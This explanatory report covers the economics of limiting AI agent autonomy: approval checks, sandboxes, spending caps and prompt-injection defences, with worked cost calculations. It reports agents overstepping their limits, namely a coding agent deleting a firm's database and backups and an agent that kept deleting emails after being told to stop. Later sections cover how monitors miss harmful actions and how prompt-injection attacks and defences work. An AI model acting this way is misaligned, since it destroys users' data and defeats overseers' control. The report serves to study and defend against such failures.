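# Limits on AI autonomy and their commercial cost, with health care and transport as cases

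## What limits on autonomy are, and why they cost money

The autonomy of an AI system is how much it does without a person deciding or confirming each step. Companies, regulators and users limit autonomy by fixing in advance what a system may do, having people approve or watch its actions, and keeping a way to switch it off. These limits prevent some accidents, but they also cost money because they take up people's time, slow work down and keep systems out of places where they could earn revenue.

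Coding agents, programs built on a language model that write and run software at a user's request, show both effects. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, asked permission by default before writing any file or running any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as a safe default with a drawback: "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

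An accident in April 2026 shows why an AI agent might be required to ask permission before it acts. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). It did this with a single call to the hosting company, Railway, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports. If the agent had needed a person's approval for each call, that person could have refused this one, but would also have had to review all the harmless requests that came before it.

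### Three kinds of limit

An *action limit* is a rule or technical barrier that fixes in advance what a system may do, where, and with what resources. A rental scooter's speed cap is one example. Railway added an action limit after the PocketOS deletion, so that storage a program deletes through the company's API (the interface that software uses in place of the website) now stays recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the company had already built such protections into most of the screens that people click through, but agents tend to use the API. The new limit costs little because nobody has to approve deletions, and customers who want their data permanently deleted wait only two days. Many action limits take the form of an *operating domain*, the places, conditions or cases in which a system may work, such as certain roads or a list of drugs.

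*Human supervision* is any arrangement in which a person approves, watches, assists or later checks a system's actions. Under *prior approval*, a person or an automatic check must accept an action before it takes effect, as when a supermarket attendant approves the sale of a bottle of wine at a self-checkout. Under *retrospective review*, someone checks all of the actions or a sample of them after they take effect, as an auditor does with expense claims. With *remote assistance*, people at a distance answer a machine's questions or guide it while it works. For example, an operator in an office might tell a driverless taxi how to get round a blocked lane.

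A *shutdown mechanism* is a means of halting a system, such as the red button on an escalator. An operator, an automatic trigger or a regulator may use it. Unlike an escalator, a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot simply stop, so designers also have to specify a *safe state*, the condition a system should reach when halted so that stopping does not cause harm. Asking an agent to stop is a weaker control than a switch. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* recounts how a security researcher at Meta gave an agent called OpenClaw an email inbox to handle. The agent began deleting messages and continued after the researcher told it to stop. The article concludes that barriers and approval gates outside the model govern risky actions better than a prompt telling the model to seek permission.

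None of these works perfectly. The *catch rate* of a check is the share of harmful actions that it stops. A *false stop* occurs when a check or shutdown mechanism halts a harmless action or a healthy system. People who supervise machines are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly; users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts.

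### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment. The best-known scale today is the one for cars in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a body of engineers that writes vehicle standards.

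| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency interventions | Drives | Not applicable |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, continuously | Does the rest and watches the road | Limited |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | Limited |
| 3 | Does all the driving | Need not watch, but must take over on request | Limited |
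| 4 | Does all the driving and reaches a safe state unaided | Rides as a passenger | Limited |
| 5 | Same as level 4 | Rides as a passenger | Anywhere a typical driver could reasonably drive |

NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the US road safety agency's plain-language version of the levels, puts the main break between levels 2 and 3, where "you drive" becomes "system drives". For a taxi company, the break between levels 3 and 4 matters more, because a level 3 car still needs a paid person ready to take over. A level 4 car handles its own failures, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, turning on its hazard lights, cutting its propulsion and calling roadside assistance.

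*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale for software agents based on the user's role. Its example keeps the agent's tools and the request the same each time and changes only the design. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when the user clicks a button. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two split the work, any part of which the user can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent runs the project and consults the user for preferences and expertise, and the user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over the work. At level 4 the user is an *approver*,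 who hears from the agent only when it needs a password, gets stuck, or needs approval for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an *observer*. The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its activity logs or hit an emergency off-switch.

The same level number means different things on the two scales. A level 4 agent still stops for human approval, while a level 4 car needs no human as long as it stays within its operating domain. The SAE scale also combines who does the driving and where the car may go into one number, while Feng and colleagues consider only the first.

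### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that an AI agent's autonomy does not simply follow from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action, and a mediocre one can safely run alone on a simple, well-defined job. They also separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly the capacity to carry out intended actions and depends on an agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency but can run all day unwatched. A business can therefore limit an agent's tools instead of its autonomy, because an agent that can do little damage needs little supervision.

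SAE International's standard for driving automation states that a higher level is not a better one. SAE notes that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, and that a level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The levels express what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so a level 4 prototype is still level 4 when a test driver is at the wheel.

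Actual use also offers some evidence that ability alone does not determine autonomy. Claude Code's longest stretches of work without intervention (the top 0.1% of turns) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports the findings of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas ability alone should have produced a jump with each new model. This evidence is suggestive at best, since users may need weeks to learn what a new model can handle. Ability clearly does set a ceiling, and developers choose a level somewhere below it. Morris and colleagues, whose scale *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, tie the higher levels of autonomy to progress in capability.

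The length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own has been rising fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by how long their tasks would take a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the leading model on METR's software tasks succeeded about half the time at tasks of around five hours, and that a successor released two and a half months later reached about twelve hours. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models are weaker at judgment. When METR had them design new tests of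 AI, its staff found none of the tests useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026). Use has grown too, and Anthropic says the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool.

### What a restriction costs and what it earns

Restrictions cost money first through labour and delay, because somebody has to read the approval prompts and the agent waits until they do. Longer tasks make this supervision more expensive, since a week-long job contains far more steps to approve than a ten-minute one. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, observes that once sessions last for hours, or one person runs several in parallel, reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic's "auto mode" replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check, and in August 2026 the company began making it the default.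 Among Anthropic's business customers, those using the mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure is the seller's own, and because these customers had opted in, some of the gap may come from keener users rather than from fewer interruptions.

Firms also bar their systems from some tasks entirely. In early 2025, technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could also empty it. A firm that holds back a product this way may lose sales to a competitor.

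A restriction can also narrow coverage. NHTSA describes automated driving systems as operating only in limited, designated locations and conditions. People who cannot drive lose the most from this, because only a level 5 car could take them everywhere that other people drive themselves. However, not every limit is set for safety. SAE International points out that a manufacturer may choose the limits for business reasons, such as revenue potential.

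The last cost is idle equipment. A driverless taxi waiting on the hard shoulder for roadside assistance carries no passengers, and its owner keeps paying for it.

But a restriction can also raise a system's value, most obviously by preventing losses. Inside Anthropic, an agent once tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. Some of the benefit of a good check goes to people other than the firm running the system and its customers. Harm to these outsiders, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi, is called *external harm*, and the firm may not count it in full.

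Customers will also hand over more work when they know the worst that can happen. The United Nations University article makes this case for public institutions, which hold sensitive data and owe a duty of care. It suggests that agents may have to lose some freedom before large organisations can use them widely. Garner Health, a company that uses Claude Code, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. This account is a vendor's success story, but it shows a firm extending an agent to its whole staff with a check in place.

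Finally, a limit may be a condition of being allowed to operate. In *Chilling autonomy*, Cihon argues that policymakers can already use existing law on liability, consumer protection and cyber crime to steer developers towards agents that people can oversee. Feng and colleagues would go further and have an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. A developer would need a new certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, which would add to its costs.

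### The dispute over full autonomy

How much autonomy to allow AI systems is contested. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that people take on more risk as they cede more control to a system. They collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news and research, sorted them under fourteen values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and assessed how greater autonomy affects each value. They found that it increases some benefits, including efficiency and help for the user, but also the risks to safety, security and privacy. Steps that look harmless individually can combine to cause harm, and errors lead to further errors. Developers can block dangerous actions while they control which code an agent can run, but an agent that writes and executes code beyond their constraints can act in ways nobody foresaw.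 Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit at that level of autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control.

Their method shows whether risk rises or falls, but not by how much, so a firm cannot use it to decide whether moving from consultant to approver is worth it. It has also become harder to say where the line they draw falls. Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, and whether that counts as full autonomy depends on how firmly the limits around them hold.

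Their historical example is from 1980, when US computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way, and people found the error by checking other warning systems. This is a strong argument for human checks where a mistake is irreversible and there is time to check. It is a weaker argument where waiting does harm or where the person adds little.

People who want more autonomy emphasize those cases. Mitchell and colleagues report that supporters of fully autonomous AI expect it to compensate for human error, help with problems such as hunger and climate change, and bring large economic gains. *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, a US government page from 2018, based its case for driverless cars on their potential to save lives, which implies that holding back a car that drives better than people also leads to deaths. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 agents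 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they acknowledge that a user can make the result worse when the material is too complex to follow.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about particular tasks: whether someone can undo a mistake, what a delay costs, and whether the person reviewing the work would notice anything wrong. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but it still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the kind of system PocketOS lost.

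## When a limit is worth its cost: a calculation

Having a person review an AI system's actions costs money on every action but saves money only on the few that would have done harm. Whether the review is worth paying for depends partly on how these costs and savings compare, and the same calculation works for an automatic check.

### The break-even point

Suppose that an action is harmful with probability *p*, and that a harmful action costs *L* dollars in total, although the firm running the system may pay only part of that. Checking an action costs *c* dollars in labour and delay. The check stops a share *r* of the harmful actions, which is its catch rate. It also stops a share *f* of the harmless ones by mistake, and each of these false stops costs *b* dollars. On average the check prevents a loss of r·p·L per action, so it pays when

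r·p·L > c + f·(1 − p)·b

Dividing both sides by r·p gives the smallest harm that makes the check worthwhile:

L > (c + f·(1 − p)·b) / (r·p)

In this illustration, one in a thousand of a coding agent's actions is harmful. A reviewer paid $60 an hour spends ten seconds on each request. An automatic check costs a fifth of a cent and wrongly stops four in a thousand harmless actions, and each wrongful stop costs ten cents. The two catch rates come from an experiment by Anthropic, and every other number is an assumption.

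| | Human check | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per check (c) | about $0.17 | $0.002 |
| Catch rate (r) | 0.136 | 0.89 |
| Share of false stops (f) | left out | 0.004 |
| Cost of a false stop (b) | left out | $0.10 |
| The check pays if the harm (L) exceeds | about $1,225 | about $2.70 |

Reviewing a thousand actions takes nearly three hours and costs $167. On average, one of those actions is harmful, and the reviewer misses it about six times out of seven.

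The automatic check looks so cheap partly because its false stops cost little. If each false stop left an agent idle overnight and cost $10, the threshold would rise from $2.70 to about $47. Running the check can also cost much more than a fifth of a cent. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) measured the cost of having a model verify every step of a coding agent. A run cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as one with no verifier when the agent's own model did the verifying, and 2.1 to 2.3 times as much when a small separate model did. Good verification can recover some of this cost by shortening the run, but the largest reduction observed was 19%. Checking every step would have needed a reduction of about 42% to break even, even if the verifier were free.

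### Which actions to check

The size of the harm matters most. If a mistake costs $100 to fix, the human check in the example prevents about 1.4 cents of loss per action and costs 17 cents, so it loses money even though it never stops a harmless action. If the mistake destroys a company's only copy of its customer records, the same ten-second check is well worth its cost. Irreversible actions tend to have a high L because nobody can limit the damage afterwards. Railway's 48-hour recovery period can replace an approval step because a deletion that the customer can reverse has a much lower L.

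Some systems use a rough version of this rule. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which people work alongside web-browsing and coding agents, and a model decides whether each proposed action needs approval. The system requires approval if the action is irreversible or potentially harmful, such as sending an email or making a purchase, or if the model is unsure. An ordinary web search can go ahead without approval. The decision depends mostly on L and little on p, so a person still has to approve a routine purchase that the agent almost never gets wrong.

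Taking p into account can mean removing people from the cases where a system is most reliable. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true or false with the help of an AI's estimate. When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI alone, because they gave too much weight to their own judgment. The best design let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the uncertain cases to people.

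To find this design, Agarwal and colleagues assumed that a person's accuracy depends on the estimate they see and not on which other cases the system handles alone. They then tested five designs in a second experiment, and accuracy came within 1.6 percentage points of their predictions. When they replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol in the calculation, the best design still gave some cases to people but was barely more accurate than full automation. Their measure counts every mistake equally and leaves out wages. Including wages would strengthen the argument for automation, but a few very expensive mistakes could make automation the worse choice.

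When reviewers are scarce, their hourly wage understates the value of their time. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that a reviewer who rechecks reliable software has less time for fragile software, and recommends using a fixed review budget where it improves quality most. A firm with one reviewer and ten thousand actions a day should therefore rank the actions by the loss that a minute of review would prevent, and review the highest-ranked first.

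That requires some idea of where the errors are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability, so an average error rate is a poor guide to the cost of supervision. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the tasks it does badly.

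### Checking as systems improve

The break-even harm rises as p falls. If the coding agent improves until only one action in ten thousand is harmful, the human check pays for itself only when a harmful action would do at least about $12,250 of damage, and the automatic check only when it would do at least about $27. A firm that keeps its old approval rules is then paying for checks that cost more than the harm they prevent, unless it has also given the agent riskier work.

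In practice a reviewer also decides how long to spend checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker searching an AI's draft for an error. It assumes that each draft has at most one serious error, that the chance of not having found it falls exponentially with search time, and that the worker knows the AI's true error rate. In the main example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to sort out if the worker misses it. Checking then saves time on average only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

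Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. Each tenfold drop in the AI's error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking, as long as checking is still worthwhile. But errors keep escaping at 0.85%, because the worker checks less as the AI improves. The finished work has fewer errors only when the AI is good enough for the worker to stop checking, or when checking gets easier, for example because each figure links to its source. The exact logarithmic rule depends on the exponential search, and Lijo shows that it fails with other search patterns.

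Trusting an AI too much is a worse mistake than trusting it too little. In the same example, a worker who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the harm from missed errors is counted. A worker who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When given an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. Human reviewers may respond differently.

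*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models another reason why people delegate too much. A person can pay attention and choose for themselves, or let the AI choose and accept the gap between its choice and their own. The loss from delegating grows with the square of that gap. Someone who thinks the gap is half its true size therefore estimates the loss at a quarter of its true size, and will let the AI make some choices that were well worth their own attention.

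The cost of a careful check may rise as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider workers who can submit an AI's answer unchanged and whose employer can see whether the result is right but not how hard they worked. If the AI is nearly always right, a lazy worker's results look almost as good as a careful one's. With a simple payment for correct answers, the pay needed to keep workers attentive grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the chance that the AI is wrong. More complicated payments based on accuracy can slow this growth but not stop it.

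This raises the cost of review in the earlier calculation. If 17 cents was just enough to pay for a careful review when one action in a thousand was harmful, the employer must pay at least $1.67 when it is one in ten thousand. The break-even harm then rises a hundredfold, from $1,225 to about $122,500, instead of tenfold. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, whose earlier result Yin and colleagues generalise, call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm may respond by delaying a better AI, by dropping human review and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers attentive.

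A fairly cheap way to keep workers attentive, proposed by Yin and colleagues, is to plant errors in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. The reward for checking carefully then depends on the number of planted errors and the size of the bonus, however rare real errors become. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or workers will be careful only when they recognise a test.

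Workers may also stop checking suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker who cares less about failure than the employer does. The worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. Because the worker's payoff is linear in the amount delegated, the best choice is all or nothing, and a slight improvement in the AI can make the worker switch from doing everything by hand to delegating without checking. A better AI can therefore lower the quality of the work even if nobody is biased or misinformed.

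Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases. They estimate that the clinician spent 107 seconds per case checking and caught 9.3% of the AI's errors. The estimated share of errors caught rests on a difference of one case, since the clinician got 15 fully right with the AI's help and the AI alone got 14. The example shows how to apply the model but doesn't measure how well clinicians check.

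Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to the whole economy. They assume that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. Verification costs more when experts' wages are high or mistakes take long to appear, and less with experience. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to show. Firms verify a task only if the cost fits their budget for it, so a growing range of work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

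The main question is whether humans have to do the verification. In the worked example, an automatic check easily outperforms a person, which is evidence against a general bottleneck. But an observer can recognise a dangerous command at once. When faults take years to appear, nobody can measure r in time to know whether an automatic checker is any good. Catalini and colleagues also warn that an AI may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

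### How much to delegate

The break-even formula treats each action separately, but one mistake often leads to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how many of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed, assuming that a review removes all the harm. If actions do not affect each other, the best policy is to review everything when the expected harm per action (p·L) exceeds the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise. If errors spread through later unreviewed actions, dropping the last few reviews increases expected harm the most.

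In the model's examples, an agent should take 78% of its actions without review if its expected harm is a third of the review cost. That share drops to 8% if the harm is 80% of the review cost, and to zero if the harm exceeds it. The model is conceptual and these figures don't come from data, but they show why a firm may want to review some actions that fail the simple test.

A firm must also decide which kinds of task to hand over to an AI. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) assume that a person and an AI each choose whatever has the highest expected value by their own beliefs and aims. They prove that the person should let the AI make every possible decision only if the two are almost perfectly aligned. The person would have to agree with the AI's preferences after learning what it believes and wants. Handing over one kind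 of decision requires much less alignment. For example, people use financial advisers whose fees they dislike because the adviser's knowledge outweighs the conflict of interest.

This is a good argument for operating domains, but a more capable agent faces different decisions from the person it replaces. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of high-stakes automated negotiations that a human would never have entered. A firm that measured p and L before giving an agent new powers may need to measure them again.

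If nobody knows whether an AI is aligned, it may be better to limit how many cases it can affect. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who chooses what patient information to show an AI that is either entirely helpful or out to do harm. Suppose a risky treatment works for 40% of patients, and the AI sees a trait that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, everyone in the smaller group and nobody else would benefit, and the AI reports this. At worst, a hostile AI reports that two thirds of the larger group would benefit when none would. Because this report matches the known 40% average, the designer cannot detect the lie and treats the larger group.

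The designer can cap this loss by showing the AI less information. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only a trait that singles out 1% of the population, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%, and it cannot help the other 99%. Giving the AI influence over more patients makes the best outcome better and the worst outcome worse, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each. An action limit, such as a spending cap, works in much the same way, because it bounds the damage even when nobody can estimate p.

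### Where the calculation breaks down

The probability of harm is hardest to estimate when it is small. After a run of audits with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of audits. Lijo uses this to show that a worker in the example above needs 352 clean drafts in a row before it is safe to stop checking. To show that fewer than one in a thousand of a coding agent's actions are harmful, a firm would need about 3,000 clean audits if the audits caught every harmful action. If they caught only 13.6%, as the human check in the example does, it would need about 22,000. By then the firm will probably have replaced the model and will have to start again.

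An average also does not show whether failures happen together. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent each take one action with a one in a thousand chance of harm. The expected number of harmful actions is one, whether or not the copies are independent. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more cause harm is below one in a million. If they all share a flaw, there is a one in a thousand chance that all of them cause harm at once, and a company that can easily absorb one loss may not survive a thousand together.

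*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) deals with part of this problem by letting an agent act only if the expected loss is low enough and the probability of a large loss is below a fixed limit. A guaranteed loss of $1 and a one in a thousand chance of losing $1,000 have the same expected loss, but a limit of one in ten thousand on the probability of losing more than $100 would allow the first and block the second. Someone still has to estimate that probability, which is difficult for the reasons above.

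A second check is also worth less if it tends to miss the same actions as the first. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example looks only at what the automatic check lets through. If the reviewer still caught 13.6% of harmful actions, the review would be worth its cost for harms above about $11,000. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed, or about 5%. At that rate, the threshold rises to about $29,000.

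A second AI used as the checker has the same weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of that correlation comes from the measure itself, because any two sensible forecasters will both be wrong when something unlikely happens. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same factual claims and found a correlation of only 0.25. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not shrink their shared blind spot. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, so the problem may grow.

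People can misjudge this overlap. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own readings, and that on average the predictions did not improve their performance. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* explains that the AI and the radiologists often relied on the same information, which the radiologists in effect counted twice.

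Many harms, such as a leaked medical record or a wrongful arrest, have no agreed price, and putting a price on a life raises questions of its own. An analyst can still use the formula in reverse, by reporting the break-even value of L and letting others decide whether the harm is worse than that. Lijo recommends this for AI tools in general. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than ten hours to deal with. People who disagree about the exact figure may still agree on whether it is above or below that.

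Finally, a check can change the behaviour it is meant to guard against. A developer who knows that someone will review the agent's commands may write vaguer instructions or skip a backup, which raises p. If the check catches 13.6% of harmful actions, a 16% increase in p cancels its benefit, and any larger increase leaves the firm with more harm than before as well as the cost of checking. If the check catches 89%, p would have to rise about ninefold to cancel the benefit. The danger is greatest when people believe that a weak check is strong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what had gone wrong.

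## Limits on what a system may do

Prior approval adds a cost every time an agent acts. An action limit costs almost nothing per action, because software enforces it once somebody has set it up. But it also blocks some harmless work, and people have to spend time changing it when the job changes. In the break-even formula, *c* is close to zero but the share of false stops, *f*, can be large.

### Lists of tools and read-only access

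The simplest limit is a list of the tools an agent may use, often called an allow-list. An agent that can search a company's documents but has no email tool cannot email a customer, whatever it reads or decides. This also blocks useful messages, such as an apology a customer is waiting for. Whoever deploys the agent has to revise the list each time the agent's job grows.

Read-only access lets an agent view information but not change it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed list of tools that the agent can use without any check and that cannot modify anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. These entries need little upkeep, because reading a file never damages it. Read-only access is enough for summarizing a contract, but an agent asked to fix a bug can only describe the fix. Read-only access also doesn't protect secrets, since an agent that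 can read a password and reach the internet can leak it.

Some changes are nearly as safe as reading. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check, because version control records each edit for the developer to review. Railway's 48-hour recovery period works on the same principle.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment in which an agent can work freely but cannot affect anything outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from late 2025, describes one for Claude Code with two boundaries. The agent can change files only in the folder where it is working, and it can connect only to approved servers, through a separate program that checks each address. If the agent tries to reach a new server, the user gets a prompt. The operating system enforces both boundaries, so they also apply to any program the agent starts.

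The limits on file access and internet access depend on each other. An agent with free internet access could send out the private files it can read, and one with free access to the computer's files could remove the block on its internet access. In the version that runs on Anthropic's servers, the login details for the user's code repository stay outside the sandbox. A separate program adds them after checking, for example, that the agent is sending its changes to the right branch.

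In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. At ten seconds per prompt and $60 an hour, as in the earlier example, that would cut the cost of a thousand prompts from $167 to about $27. Anthropic does not say how many people it observed, for how long, or whether they did the same kind of work before and after, so the figure is a rough guide to what another firm would save. It is also a measure of interruptions, not accidents.

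Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Installing a new library, looking up documentation and publishing a finished website all require access outside the sandbox.

Any access that a sandbox allows weakens its protection. Anthropic's documentation warns that a sandboxed agent with any outgoing network access can still leak the data it can read, and that one with write access to a project can still damage that project. It also notes that Claude Code's built-in file tools and its connections to outside services run outside the sandbox for shell commands, so a user has to isolate the whole program to contain them.

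The PocketOS deletion shows that permission to reach a server can be too broad. A sandbox that blocked the hosting company's servers would have prevented the deletion, but a developer who wanted the agent to manage PocketOS's hosting would have approved those servers, and approving a server usually means approving everything an agent can do there.

### Spending and rate caps

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can commit, and a rate cap limits how many actions it can take in a given time.

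Suppose a shop's AI agent issues a thousand refunds a month, averaging $30 each, and the shop caps each refund at $100. If 3% of genuine refunds are larger than that, a person has to handle 30 a month. At five minutes each and $60 an hour, this costs $150 a month. A single wrong refund can cost at most $100, but a fault that repeats a thousand times could still cost $100,000, so the shop also needs a daily cap. A cap of $2,000, twice the total on an ordinary day, would limit the damage until somebody checks the accounts. It would also block genuine refunds in the week after Christmas unless somebody raised it.

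Rate caps limit harm that builds up over many actions. When an agent inside Anthropic tried to kill processes across two thousand units of running software, a cap of ten a minute would have given people time to notice. A cap can't prevent harm from a single destructive call like the one at PocketOS.

### Separating instructions from data

In an attack called *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A tool list or a cap limits the damage. Developers can also build the agent so that it cannot follow instructions in outside text.

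The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program setting out the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts what the steps need, such as an address or an amount. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from.

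If a user asks for meeting minutes to be sent to everyone who attended, text planted in the minutes cannot add a step that deletes the inbox, because the first model fixed the steps before the minutes were opened. The planted text could still supply a false address, so the software checks each step against rules, such as one that allows a confidential file to go only to people who already have access to it. This protection does not depend on a model recognising the attack, but somebody has to write the rules for every tool and keep them up to date.

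Debenedetti and colleagues measured CaMeL's effect on task completion using AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data. Its 97 user tasks cover banking (16), the messaging app Slack (21), travel (20) and office work (40), according to *PromptArmor* (2025). An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. The difference is about seven tasks, or one in twelve of those the unprotected agent completed.

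Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of a task and the cost of an attack. If a completed task is worth $5, losing 7% of tasks costs 35 cents per task attempted. If one task in ten thousand would otherwise suffer a successful attack, the protection saves money when an attack costs more than $3,500. This estimate leaves out the cost of extra computing and of writing the rules. At this price, a travel agency might reasonably decline protection that a bank might accept.

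Other defences can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes much more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o under attack on AgentDojo. The agent completed 61% of its tasks without a defence, but only 32% with a detector that screens incoming text for planted instructions. In banking, the rate fell from 78% to 34%. If a filter discards a suspicious document, the agent also loses any legitimate content in it, such as a bill the user wanted to pay. Repeating the user's request to the model raised the overall completion rate to 70%, but doing so doesn't restrict what the agent can do.

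These results are not directly comparable with CaMeL's, and the benchmark also has flaws. In some tasks, the planted text overwrites information that the agent needs, so no agent could succeed. Part of the shortfall under attack is therefore not due to the agent or its defence.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences on five models, using attacks that adapt to the defence instead of a fixed set. Most of the defences either made the agent considerably less useful or left it insecure. On GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, one filter stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Of five defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks on that model, only Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls to what the user's request requires, still protected the agent against adaptive attacks.

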